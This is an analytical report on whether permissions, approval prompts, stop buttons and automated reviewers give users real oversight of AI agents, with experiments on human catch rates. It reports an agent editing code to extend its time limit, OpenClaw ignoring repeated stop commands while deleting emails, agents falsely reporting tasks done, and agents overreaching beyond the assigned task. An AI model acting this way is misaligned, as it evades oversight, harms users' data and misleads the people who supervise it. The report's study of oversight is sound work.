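# Whether User-Facing Controls Give People Meaningful Oversight of AI Decisions

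## What user-facing controls are and what meaningful oversight requires

A user-facing control is any part of a product that lets a user permit, limit, steer, stop, undo or contest what an AI system does. Examples include a switch that turns a feature off, a box with the choices "Allow" and "Deny", a stop button, and a form for requesting human review of an automated refusal. Such controls multiplied when companies began to sell AI agents, which take a goal in ordinary language, work out a plan and carry it out through websites, files and other software. Unlike a chatbot, which leaves its user with a bad answer when it goes wrong, an agent may already have sent an email or spent money.

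Companies cite these controls as proof that the user is in charge. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent*, the 2025 announcement of an agent inside ChatGPT, promised users that "you're always in control" because they could interrupt, take over or stop at any point. OpenAI has since withdrawn that agent mode. Its successor, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work and Codex*, lets users review progress, answer questions, change direction and approve important actions. These controls do not guarantee that a person can oversee an agent, and following one job from start to finish helps show why.

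### One trip, from the inbox to the booking

A user who has agreed by email to speak at a conference in Lisbon might tell an agent to find the dates in her inbox, book a flight and a hotel for under €900, and put everything in her calendar. Similar products exist. Google's *How Gemini plans such detailed vacation itineraries for you* describes an agent, Gemini Spark, that monitors a Gmail inbox and builds an itinerary from the bookings it finds there. Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* lists finding and booking accommodation among its browser agent's tasks.

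Her request leaves open which of three emails has the final dates and whether a 6 a.m. departure is acceptable if it saves €40. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a 2026 study for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh point out that the user of an agent hands over discretion along with the work. The system can make mistakes when it turns the goal into a plan, and again when it turns the plan into actions.

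The first controls act before any of that. In Chrome, one setting switches Gemini's browsing on or off. Connected apps have finer settings. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists them from "Always ask", under which the agent needs permission even to read the inbox, through "Allow read actions" and "Allow low-risk actions" to "Allow all actions". Each of these settings is a standing rule that tells the agent in advance whether to take a kind of action, ask first or never take it. For the trip, "Allow read actions" looks sensible because the agent can search for the dates but has to ask before it writes to the hotel. "Allow low-risk actions" is harder to judge because OpenAI, not the user, sorts the actions by risk, considering whether an action could affect another service, expose sensitive information or be difficult to undo. By that test, booking a flight she would have hated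 is no riskier than booking one she would have picked. Changing the rule also doesn't withdraw access she has already granted. To do that, she has to disconnect the account.

Some products bundle such rules into autonomy modes. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes three. In the manual mode, the user approves each action. In the automatic mode, an automated reviewer, which is itself a model, allows or blocks most actions in the user's place. In the third mode, "Skip all approvals", actions run without any check. The default matters because many people never change it. In August 2026, Anthropic made the automatic mode standard for most individual and team users of its programming agent. It extended that default to new sessions in most of its apps in October, according to an update to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Many of these users now have to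 switch on the prompt before each action, which is probably the control most people would think of first.

If the user types the €900 ceiling into the request, it is an instruction, which the agent may misread or lose. A payment card that declines anything above €900 is an enforced limit, which software imposes whatever the agent does. Even this kind of limit holds only if the agent cannot change it. Passi and Singh describe tests in which The AI Scientist, a research agent from Sakana AI, tried to edit the code to extend a time limit when its experiments exceeded it.

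The next control is plan review, in which the user approves or rejects the whole plan before work starts. Google asks users to check that Gemini has understood their prompt, the page and their personal information before clicking "Start Task". Users can catch a plan for the wrong week at this point, when it is easy to fix. But the plan cannot include facts the agent has yet to discover, such as that the only hotel within budget gives no refunds. Users also cannot count on getting a plan. Claude's older side panel in Chrome shows one that lists the websites and the approach. In the newer panel, the agent may ask a question or two, then begins without showing a plan.

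An approval prompt asks the user to allow or refuse a single action, such as sending a message or submitting a form. OpenAI's prompt describes the app and the proposed action. Besides "Deny" and "Allow once", it may offer "Allow low-risk actions" and "Always allow". A user who hurriedly picks either of these to let one email through also creates a standing rule for later ones. Suppose the agent reads the whole email thread and drafts an acceptance of the organisers' dinner invitation. That would be overreach, an action beyond the task the user gave, and a prompt before sending gives her the chance to refuse. Google may ask the user to take over for some steps, including final payment and accepting terms of service. However, it says only that Gemini "aims to ask" before sensitive steps, and it lists a purchase without permission among the possible mistakes. Anthropic bars its browser agent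 from making purchases under any setting, so she would have to pay for the flight herself.

A user can interrupt an agent while it is running. In a report on agents that accompanies the Singapore Consensus, an international research agenda, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) call for human operators to be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent, and for the agent to have no way of tampering with those powers. In practice, a stop button may halt only part of a task. If she uses Gemini Spark and presses "Stop" in Chrome's side panel, the browsing ends, but the task may continue, perhaps in a remote browser or through another tool. A second "Stop", in Spark's own text box, cancels the task. Reversing an agent's actions is harder than stopping it, because many of their effects are outside the product. She can delete a calendar entry, but if the agent has bought a plane ticket,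 the airline decides whether to refund it.

Last, she can review the result. Chrome's history marks the sites that Gemini visited, which is worth checking because Google concedes that Gemini may confirm a task as done when it is not. An agent can also reach a correct result by a bad method. In a biology laboratory that Passi and Singh observed, an agent had to compare the average speed of a group of fruit flies with a light on and off. Its figures fell within the accepted tolerance. The researchers discovered only by retracing its steps that it had used a single fly to represent the group, and that this fly happened to move at close to the average speed. Similarly, an agent could find her the right flight at the right price by giving her passport number to four comparison sites.

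### Feeds, personal data and decisions about people

Users have no chance to say no to many AI decisions. A social media feed ranks far more posts in a day than anyone would want to approve one by one, so users get preference settings instead, such as a "show me less of this" button or a choice between a ranked and a chronological feed. Other settings cover personal data. OpenAI gives people on personal plans a setting called "Improve the model for everyone", which covers the use of their data in training. It is separate from the app permissions, so setting every app to "Always ask" changes nothing about training.

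A user who changes a preference setting later sees a somewhat different mix of posts but cannot tell which ones the setting removed. She also influences the system without meaning to. Oxford Internet Institute's *Evaluating and Enhancing User Control in Human-AI Systems*, the outline of a research project from 2023 and 2024, notes that people often supply data about their preferences unknowingly when they use such systems. If a feed learns from how long she lingers on a video, that may affect what she sees more than the settings she chose.

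A request for human review differs from the previous controls because it concerns a decision someone else's system has made about a person, such as refusing a loan or rejecting a job application. It comes after the decision and helps only people who know there is a decision to contest.

The people in these examples have different controls. The traveller is a user. She runs the agent for her own purposes and has whatever settings, prompts and buttons the product provides, or fewer if her employer manages the account. A bank employee who checks an AI system's loan recommendations is a professional reviewer. Oversight is part of the employee's job, which includes the power to override or escalate a recommendation. The loan applicant is a decision subject, meaning someone an organisation makes an AI-assisted decision about. The applicant may never see the system and can only ask for an explanation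 or for a human to review the decision.

European law also treats assigned overseers and private end-users differently. *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues), the report of a 2025 research seminar, includes a summary of the rules by the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg. Under the EU's AI Act, an organisation that deploys a high-risk system must assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, while private end-users have no duty of oversight. Lauber-Rönsberg also considers a check made only at an affected person's request to be human involvement, though it goes beyond what the Act means by oversight. The law has its own tests for when such a review is meaningful. Bengio and colleagues note that a separate article of the Act gives affected people a right to an explanation of the main elements of a decision.

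One person can be in two of these positions at once. If the Lisbon hotel's fraud filter rejects the traveller's card, she is the user of her agent and the decision subject of the filter, and the agent's controls won't help her with the filter.

### Formal control and effective control

The private user has no training for oversight and no legal duty to do it. Google nevertheless tells her that she is "responsible for Gemini's actions during a task", including unexpected purchases. Formal control means having a control that ought to change a decision, whether or not one can use it well, while effective control means being able to notice a decision one would reject and change it in time. If a prompt reads "Submit form on airline site?" and leaves out that the fare is non-refundable and the flight lands a day late, the traveller has formal but not effective control over the booking, although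 her click will look like consent afterwards. Passi and Singh make a similar point about the human "in the loop": "A loop can exist formally while failing substantively." They worry about blame as well as safety, since a person who approved something on the record can be held responsible for a failure that they had no real chance to prevent.

What would effective control take? Passi and Singh propose four conditions.

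- **Knowledge**: the user adequately understands what the system can do, where it tends to fail and what its controls change.
- **Observation**: she can see and interpret what the agent is doing on this occasion, including its intermediate steps and assumptions.
- **Control**: she can direct the work, for example by limiting tools and data or by forbidding certain actions.
- **Timely intervention**: she can pause, redirect, roll back or shut down the agent before errors compound.

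The last condition depends on the other three. Observation also requires more than a complete log. In one study that Passi and Singh cite, five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer a trivia question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The answer was two cities, and few users would read that many messages to check it.

A case from February 2026 shows how a stop command can fail. Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment at Meta, asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent running on her Mac mini, to suggest what to archive or delete in her inbox and to do nothing until she said so. The inbox was so large that the software condensed the conversation to save space. Her instruction to wait was lost, and the agent started deleting emails. From her phone she wrote "Do not do that", a minute later "Stop don't do anything", and a minute after that "STOP OPENCLAW", but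 the agent kept issuing commands. She had to run to the computer to stop the agent. Willison (2026) reproduces her posts and her screenshot of the exchange. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, reports that hundreds of emails were lost.

Yue could observe the agent because its commands appeared on her phone. Had the phone been in a bag, she would not have pressed even a perfect stop button. But she lacked knowledge beforehand. The same routine had worked on a small test inbox, so she had no warning that a large one could push her instruction out, and no reason to stay near the machine. She also lacked control from her phone, because the agent received "stop" as one more message to process. Bengio and colleagues ask developers to build shutdown mechanisms outside the agent's own reasoning, which would have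 given her that control. By the time she reached a control that worked, it was too late for much of her mail. One incident cannot show how often this happens, but ordinary features create the same risk. ChatGPT Work can start a task whenever a new email arrives, and Google's *Use Gemini Agent for multi-step tasks in Gemini Apps* warns that a user who is offline may be unable to stop a scheduled action.

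Langer and colleagues instead hold that effective oversight depends on epistemic access, causal power, self-control and fitting intentions. Epistemic access covers roughly what Passi and Singh call knowledge and observation, and causal power covers control and the means to intervene. Self-control and fitting intentions have no counterpart in the Data & Society list, and they may matter most for private users. A traveller rushing to finish a booking before her train leaves can know enough, see what the system is doing and be able to stop it, and still approve the wrong hotel. In a talk at the seminar, Markus Langer and Sarah Sterz went further and argued that a person is effective at oversight if and only if they are morally responsible and have fitting intentions. If they are right, Google's statement about responsibility may determine who pays for the flight, but it cannot make the user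 an overseer. Both lists are conceptual, and neither comes from a test of whether people who meet the conditions catch more errors.

Researchers have named some of the ways these conditions fail. Approval fatigue is the decline in attention that comes with answering many similar prompts. The traveller reads the first request to submit a form but approves the twentieth without reading it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of looking for evidence oneself, as when she trusts "cheapest available" and never opens an airline's site. Information asymmetry means that the system or its maker has information about a decision that the user needs but lacks, as when the agent may have compared forty hotels but shows her only one.

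### Counting catches and false stops

Part of effective control can be measured. The catch rate is the share of harmful or unauthorised actions that a reviewer, human or model, stops. The false-stop rate is the share of legitimate actions that the reviewer stops. Suppose an agent proposes 100 actions, of which 10 are harmful and 90 legitimate, and four reviewers each review all 100.

| Reviewer | Harmful actions stopped (of 10) | Legitimate actions stopped (of 90) | Catch rate | False-stop rate | Correct decisions (of 100) |
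|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 90 |
| Stops everything | 10 | 90 | 100% | 100% | 10 |
| Tosses a coin (on average) | 5 | 45 | 50% | 50% | 50 |
| Reads with care | 8 | 9 | 80% | 10% | 89 |

A reviewer can get a perfect catch rate by stopping everything and a perfect false-stop rate by stopping nothing, so both rates are needed to tell the careful reader from someone flipping a coin. The share of correct decisions is misleading here because it is higher for the reviewer who approves everything (90 percent) than for the careful reader (89 percent).

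The share of actions that are harmful also matters. Of the careful reader's 17 stops, 9 are mistakes. If only 1 action in 100 were harmful, the same two rates would produce about 12 false stops for every correct one, and a user who faced that many needless interruptions might well turn the reviewer off.

Published figures often omit either the catch rate or the false-stop rate. Anthropic reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers caught 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands and its automated reviewer caught 89 per cent. The company gives no false-stop rate for either, so the comparison does not show how much legitimate work each would have held up. Anthropic also cites a customer, the payroll company Gusto, where the reviewer blocks something in about 10 per cent of sessions, and takes this as evidence that the reviewer is useful without slowing legitimate tasks. The frequency of blocks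 cannot establish that; someone would have to review the blocked actions and judge which should have been stopped.

That judgment is fairly easy for a command that wipes a disk, but much harder for the trip, where the action that most needs stopping may be a safe booking at a hotel this traveller would have turned down.

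## Theoretical arguments that more controls need not bring more control

An extra control can burden even a user who would rather ignore it, since a prompt takes time to answer, a setting forces a choice, and both leave a record that the user agreed. Several arguments start from these burdens and conclude that adding controls to a product can leave its user with less control. Most of these arguments have a decent reply, though the replies tend to favour a few well-placed controls over a prompt wherever something might go wrong.

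### The number of prompts

Suppose a user answers N approval prompts, a share p of the proposed actions is harmful, and the user's catch rate is c. The expected number of harmful actions that get through is

N × p × (1 − c)

Someone who works all day with a programming agent might see 200 prompts a day. If 1 action in 1,000 is harmful, that person will face 50 harmful actions in a year of 250 working days. If they catch 14% of them, about the rate Anthropic reported for its paid testers, they will miss 43. A reviewer that catches 89%, the rate Anthropic reported for its automated reviewer, would miss about 6.

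Reading 200 prompts a day carefully, at 30 seconds each, takes 100 minutes a day, or more than 400 hours over the year, to find 50 bad actions. Spending 3 seconds on each takes only 10 minutes a day, and most people will probably do that instead.

So far, the argument shows that prompts leave some harm in place, but not that more prompts leave more harm. If the catch rate c stays fixed, adding a prompt before an action that would otherwise have run unchecked can only lower the total. For more prompts to leave more harm, the catch rate must fall as prompts are added. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulated this case. Software scored 125 actions of a coding agent for risk and sent those above a threshold to a simulated reviewer. The reviewer made no mistakes up to a set capacity, then lost two percentage points of reliability with every further check, down to a floor of 20 per cent.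 With a capacity of 25 checks, reliability falls to 60 per cent by the 45th check and reaches the floor by the 65th. When this reviewer had to check every action, 57 per cent of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42 per cent when the software sent only 64 per cent of the actions.

Turan assumed the fatigue curve and did not measure it, so the result is not evidence about people. Turan also labelled two-thirds of the test actions as needing approval or an outright block, which is odd for this purpose because real users are supposed to tire from seeing almost nothing but harmless actions. The simulation does illustrate how asking users to approve every action can be less safe than asking about only some, if attention declines with use and the software can tell risky actions from safe ones at least a little.

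The value of p also depends on who judges the agent's actions. Turan had a language model label the same 125 actions in three personas. It labeled 87 of them safe in the pragmatic persona and 45 in the cautious one. Two users of the same agent could disagree just as widely about how many of its actions they would want to stop.

The obvious reply is to ask less often. In the ten minutes it takes to glance at 200 prompts, a user could spend 30 seconds on each of 20. Suppose the software picks out the 20 riskiest actions a day, these include nine-tenths of the harmful ones, and a careful reader stops 80 per cent of the harmful actions she sees. Over the year, 14 harmful actions would get through instead of 43. Even much less accurate sorting would match glancing at everything, which stops 7 of the year's 50 harmful actions. The selection would need to include only 9 of the 50, and a random tenth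 would include about 5.

Companies are already moving toward having people review only some actions. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Microsoft told a US government consultation that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to human reviewers. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a typical arrangement, in which software blocks some actions, allows others, and shows the user only the rest. Reversibility matters a great deal here because a user who can restore yesterday's files doesn't need to catch every bad edit beforehand. But she now depends on the software to sort actions correctly. If it wrongly classifies an irreversible action as low risk, she never sees it and can't stop it.

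Sampling also reduces the attention a user needs to give. A user who checks a random tenth of the agent's finished actions, and recognises 80 per cent of the faults she looks at, has an 8 per cent chance of noticing any one fault. If the same fault happens 50 times, her chance of noticing it at least once is 1 − 0.92^50, or about 98 per cent. Sampling therefore works well for repeated faults, such as filing receipts in the wrong folder, but is nearly useless for a fault that happens once, such as deleting a database.

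### Rare errors and reliable machines

Harmful actions may also become harder to catch because they are rare. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which discussed industrial control rooms where operators watched automatic equipment and took over when it failed. She noted that studies of vigilance had found that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. She added that operators will not closely monitor equipment that has worked acceptably for a long time. Managers had tried to enforce attention by making operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are, and clicking "Allow" takes even less thought.

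The argument about AI agents is that people pay less attention to a source that rarely shows them errors. Better agents make fewer errors, so their users should catch a smaller share of those that remain.

Research on visual search supports the first premise. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* describes a simulated baggage check by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner in which viewers found about 93 per cent of the targets when half the images contained one, but about 70 per cent when only 1 image in 100 did. People who search for rare targets become less willing to say that a target is there, so they raise fewer false alarms but miss more targets. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* explains that they also look at fewer objects and decide sooner that no target is there.

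These experiments resemble approval prompts more closely than Bainbridge's control rooms do. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that the classic vigilance studies used fleeting signals, while a screening image stays up until the viewer moves on. An approval prompt also waits for the user. However, spotting a knife in a suitcase is not the same as judging whether an agent should send an email, and the effect doesn't appear in every study. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no rise in misses for rare lesions, even among novices, possibly because the task was fairly easy. A request to wipe a whole disk might likewise stand out however rare it is, but a wrong booking that looks like the last thirty right ones probably won't.

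Users can also miss a larger share of errors but fewer in total when errors are rare. At the viewers' miss rates, 1,000 baggage images would produce 35 missed targets if half the images contained one, but only 3 if 1 in 100 did. A reliable agent with an inattentive user may well do less damage than a poor agent with an alert user. In that case, the user's safety comes from the agent's reliability, and her approvals add little to it.

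A user may be right to approve prompts without reading them. If 1 action in 1,000 is harmful and she catches 80 per cent of the harmful ones when she reads, she has to read 1,250 prompts for every harmful action she stops, which takes more than ten hours at 30 seconds each. If a typical mistake takes an hour to put right, clicking through is the sensible policy. This is rational trust in a system that is usually right. It differs from automation bias because someone who trusts rationally slows down when the stakes rise or something looks wrong, while someone with automation bias accepts the output anyway. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* cites flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots had error rates of around 55 per cent even though they could have checked information that would have exposed the fault. The effort of checking can hardly explain those errors.

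The distinction matters less for oversight than it seems, because neither person independently checks anything when approving. Trust can also be rational for the user but not for others affected. Spending ten hours reading isn't worthwhile for her if she alone bears the loss, but a client whose records the agent might leak would want her to read.

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments and concluded that complacency arises when manual tasks compete with the automated task for the operator's attention. People who start an agent so they can do other work are normally in this situation.

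*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) suggests testing whether reviewers notice errors by showing them materially wrong proposals, with software blocking the action before it takes effect. If approval is a formality, the agent is more autonomous than described in its written policy. Planting errors makes sense as a test, but it has a weaker record as a remedy for missed errors. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes several attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to help people find rare targets, such as pairing searchers and forcing them to slow down. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and these also raised false alarms. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, planted cases did not improve sensitivity over a second reader. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a machine's failure rate because operators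 would stop trusting the machine.

Bainbridge preferred to rely less on human attention, with alarms to detect problems and automatic shutdown where stopping the equipment is simple and cheap. An aircraft cannot shut itself down in flight, but a browser agent can usually stop partway through a task. If the Lisbon hotel's price changes between the search and the booking form, the agent can stop there, which delays the booking by a few minutes.

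### What the prompt leaves out

An attentive user can still approve a wrong action if the approval prompt leaves out the fact that makes it wrong. The maker of an agent has test results that show where it tends to fail, and knows how the product sorts actions by risk. The history of a run contains the pages the agent read, the tools it called, the options it dropped and any instructions it encountered, including ones planted by a stranger. The prompt may show only the name of an app and one proposed action. In the traveller's case, the maker might know that the agent often misreads dates in forwarded emails, and the history might contain two conflicting dates for the conference. If the prompt gives only the hotel and the price, she won't find the conflict however carefully she reads it.

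Adding prompts that don't explain what an agent's action will do gives users more decisions to make without the information they need to make them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and counted user review as a factor in 105. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code is in the script. The reports cover only cases that went wrong, so they can't show how often prompts mislead people, but they do show how someone can read a whole prompt and still not know what they are allowing.

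Few users would read a complete log, and even those who did could be misled. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that an agent's stated reasoning may not reflect what drove its actions. A summary is easier to read, but then the user relies on the system she is supposed to check. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* notes that Google DeepMind researchers expect attackers to exploit this reliance with harmless-looking summaries.

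Finer controls can widen the gap between what users are asked to decide and what they understand. To set one switch for web browsing, a user needs only a rough idea of whether she wants the agent on the web. Setting permissions for four kinds of action in each of ten apps takes 40 decisions, and for each one she has to know what a permission such as "modify" allows in that app. More powerful prompts have the same problem. Amazon's Bedrock Agents can ask for a plain confirmation or hand control back to a person, who may change the details of an action before it runs. This helps an engineer who knows what the details should be, but other users would just submit them unchanged.

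The information asymmetry is hardly an objection to controls that rely on what the user already knows. The traveller knows her budget, who must not get her passport number, and which folder holds the only copy of her slides. A card that declines anything over €900 works whether or not she understands how the agent chooses hotels. The asymmetry is a serious objection to a setting like "Allow low-risk actions", because that setting depends on a classification she cannot inspect.

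Better prompts would help too, for instance by stating that a fare is non-refundable. Mitchell and colleagues agree that better tools are part of the answer but say they are not enough, since explanations can be wrong and users rarely study them in detail. A record may be worth keeping even if no user reads it. In *Notice After Notice-and-Consent*, Susser argues that privacy disclosures are valuable even if the consent frameworks around them fail. An agent's log can similarly help whoever has to reconstruct a failure.

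### Rules chosen in advance

A standing rule spares the user most prompts, but it has her decide once, before she knows which situations the rule will cover. The legal scholar Daniel Solove made the classic case against this sort of choice in *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma* (2013). He describes a legal approach that gives people rights over their data and leaves them to weigh the costs and benefits. Many people don't read privacy notices or don't understand them, but Solove argues that the approach would fail even for rational, well-informed people, for three structural reasons.

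- **Scale**: too many organisations hold data about each person. Solove compares the situation to that of a student with five or six professors, each of whom sets a reasonable amount of reading for the same evening.
- **Aggregation**: harmless facts combine. Someone who reveals one fact this year and another the next may have no idea that together they disclose a third, which she would have kept to herself.
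- **Timing**: people must judge the harm when they hand over the data, long before anyone has decided how to use it.

Solove concludes that consent legitimises nearly any use of data without giving people meaningful control.

Agent settings interact in much the same way. If the traveller shares her calendar with colleagues, an agent that can read her email and edit her calendar could copy the details of a medical appointment from her inbox into an entry that the whole office can read. Each permission seems reasonable, and she would not see the risk by considering either one alone. Ten settings form 45 pairs, and if each setting offers "allow", "ask" and "never", there are 59,049 possible combinations. Splitting the settings further might let her rule out this leak, but as Solove observes of privacy choices, finer options also bring more complexity and a greater risk of confusion.

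The analogy has limits. A user has one or two agents, while Solove says an average American visited about a hundred websites each month, so scale is less of a problem. Feedback is also often quicker. Her colleagues may mention the calendar entry the same afternoon, and she can change the rule, whereas people may never learn what a company inferred from their data. But aggregation is probably worse with agents, because people want them to combine information from several apps.

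Solove does not think regulators should simply choose for everyone either. Many uses of data have both benefits and drawbacks, people weigh these differently, and a paternalistic rule takes away their choice more directly than a bad consent form does. Summarizing the article, Solove recommends accepting that people can manage their privacy only selectively, shifting the law's focus to later uses of data, and writing more substantive rules. Solove (2021) moves further from individual choice, calling managing one's privacy a project that "does not scale" and arguing that the law should regulate the architecture that structures how information is used.

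If the user decides later, when the agent is about to act, she has the context but is back to answering 200 approval prompts a day. A few rules avoid this trade-off because their merit hardly depends on context. Examples are "keep deleted files for 30 days" and, at least for someone who doesn't want an agent to pay for anything, "never transfer money."

Good defaults make users safer without giving them any control. They protect people who never open the settings, and the maker is in a better position to choose them because it has seen far more failures than any one user. But the choice is the maker's, and a company that sells an agent on convenience has its own reasons to prefer fewer interruptions.

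### Blame and skill

Controls also affect who takes the blame when something goes wrong. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that people often blame an accident on a human who had little control over the automated system. The human absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver. Elish reasons that after an accident, people look for someone who could have intervened, and that automation tends to leave a person formally in charge while reducing the information, practice or time they need to intervene.

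At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators shut off emergency pumps because they believed there was too much water in the system. Headlines blamed human error, but the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level. In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car, a modified Volvo, killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The Volvo's own safety features, including automatic braking, were off while Uber's software drove. Volvo's system would probably have stopped the car in time. In effect, a safety driver's attention had replaced an automatic brake. Within days, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and did not rule out charges against the driver.

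Elish chose well-known accidents and studied how the press and official reports described them, so the cases cannot show how often blame is misplaced. Elish also accepts that the operators' actions made matters worse at Three Mile Island. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, is a counterexample. When it gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press blamed the computer and not the technicians. The technicians could have known about the fault only from patients' reports of pain, and investigators had traced it to the manufacturer before the story became public. A user who had clicked "Allow" for an AI agent would find it harder to argue that they could not have known about a fault.

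A user who has to pay for a bad booking may read the next prompt more carefully, but this helps only if reading it would reveal the problem. If the prompt leaves out the decisive fact, the threat of blame will make her anxious without making her better at catching errors. It would make more sense to hold the company responsible for what its prompt omits, and the user for what she could have seen.

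Over time, the user may also lose the ability to judge what she sees. Bainbridge noted that skills fade without practice, so an experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may no longer be experienced when the equipment fails. Failures also require more skill than normal work because they are unusual. Operators also needed to know the current state of the plant, and those who ran a process by hand might arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. The user of an agent, however, may have to answer a prompt as soon as she returns from another task.

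Mitchell and colleagues apply this argument to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer", because the more work people hand over, the less they practise the judgement they need to check it. They also describe a possible feedback loop in which developers train agents on approvals as a sign of success. Hasty approvals from tired users would then train agents to produce confident summaries and oversimplified plans, which are easier to approve without thinking.

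Much of the evidence they cite comes from neighbouring activities, such as writing essays with a chatbot, or from programmers' accounts of their own experience. This makes the decline plausible but doesn't show how fast or how far it lowers a user's catch rate. Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They answer that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions the user must authorise as they unfold. The distinction is fair but doesn't rule out adaptation. Longer experience with other machines is not encouraging. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a review of case studies from three fields, found that Bainbridge's ironies remained even though technology had become faster and more reliable.

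The loss of skill probably affects some users much more than others. A programmer who stops writing code may become worse at spotting flaws in the agent's code. The traveller should still know which hotel she would like, since that is not a professional skill, but she may lose track of what a flight to Lisbon normally costs.

Employers could adopt most of the remedies that Mitchell and colleagues propose, such as scheduling breaks, rotating staff, having people regularly work without AI, and making sure that whoever approves an action does not profit from it. The traveller can do little of this because she is both the agent's overseer and the person who wants the booking finished, and she has no colleague to take the next shift. She depends on what the maker builds, such as firm limits on what the agent may do without approval, or batch review, in which the agent completes a unit of work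 and presents the changes together. For her trip, batch review could show the flight, the hotel and the calendar entries on one screen, with the conflicting conference dates beside them, before she pays for anything.

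## Experiments on approving or blocking an AI agent's actions

Experimenters can measure how well people review an agent's actions by showing them a bad action and counting how many refuse it. In three experiments from 2026 that did this, people stopped between 14 and 76 per cent of the actions they were supposed to stop, depending on the study and the design of the control.

### One dangerous command in a coding session

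Anthropic published the largest of the three experiments in August, in the article announcing that its automated reviewer would become the default. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the evaluation focused on their answers to approval prompts. Partway through each session, one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving it did no damage. Anthropic then compared the testers' answers with its automated reviewer's decisions on the same commands.

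| | Automated reviewer blocked | Automated reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 (89%) | 116 | 1,053 |

Anthropic reports how many commands the testers refused and how many the reviewer blocked. It also reports that the reviewer blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers refused 6 that the reviewer missed. The following figures are calculated from those counts. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, only 6 more than the 937 the reviewer blocked. The testers refused about 15 per cent of the commands that the reviewer caught but only 5 per cent of those it missed, so the commands it missed seem to have been harder for people to catch too.

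The testers also refused a smaller share of the dangerous commands as they went on, from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent once they had answered 50 or more prompts. The reviewer's rate stayed flat. Turan's simulation had to assume a decline of this kind, and even the testers' early rate is below the 20 per cent minimum that Turan assumed for a tired reviewer. Someone whose refusal rate fell like this while answering 200 prompts a day would stop at most 8 per cent of the harmful actions among them. The decline may partly reflect differences between testers, however, because those who got through 50 prompts may have been hasty from the start. Anthropic does not say whether it randomised when the dangerous command appeared.

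The result also calls for caution because Anthropic sells the agent and used it to justify a default that makes the product more convenient. The testers were working in a disposable environment, where approving a destructive command might have had no consequences for them. A developer working with her own files could well be more careful. The commands were also "clearly dangerous", the kind the reviewer is built to block, so a test with ambiguous commands might have shown a smaller gap.

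The missing false-stop rates matter most, because a tester who refused 13.6 per cent of all prompts at random would have scored the same as the real testers. This probably did not happen, since users in real sessions reject only about 3 per cent of prompts, but the study cannot rule it out. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering article Anthropic published in March 2026, separately reports that an earlier version of the machine reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 actions from the company's own staff. No human reviewers assessed those actions for comparison.

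### Eighteen actions in an ordinary day

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied people who have more in common with the Lisbon traveller than with a programmer. The 113 participants lived in the United States and did not work in software. Each spent about 11 minutes supervising an assistant through the same simulated day of emails, an airport trip and travel plans. The assistant took 18 actions. Eleven were part of the assigned task, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach:

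- calling the airport to confirm the flight
- adding $12 travel insurance
- buying a $25 lounge pass
- permanently deleting an old timesheet
- posting publicly that the user was travelling
- reading recent bank transactions
- reading private messages

One group approved or denied every action. In a second group, an automated reviewer allowed 8 of the actions and passed the other 10 to the participant. People in the third group first set their own standing rules by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information. Five harmless actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

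| Design | People | Prompts per person | Overreach blocked | Time per person, including writing rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action | 34 | 18.0 | 59.6% | 142 s |
| Automated review, with doubtful actions passed to the user | 44 | 10.0 | 53.9% | 120 s |
| User's own standing rules | 35 | 10.9 | 39.6% | 129 s |

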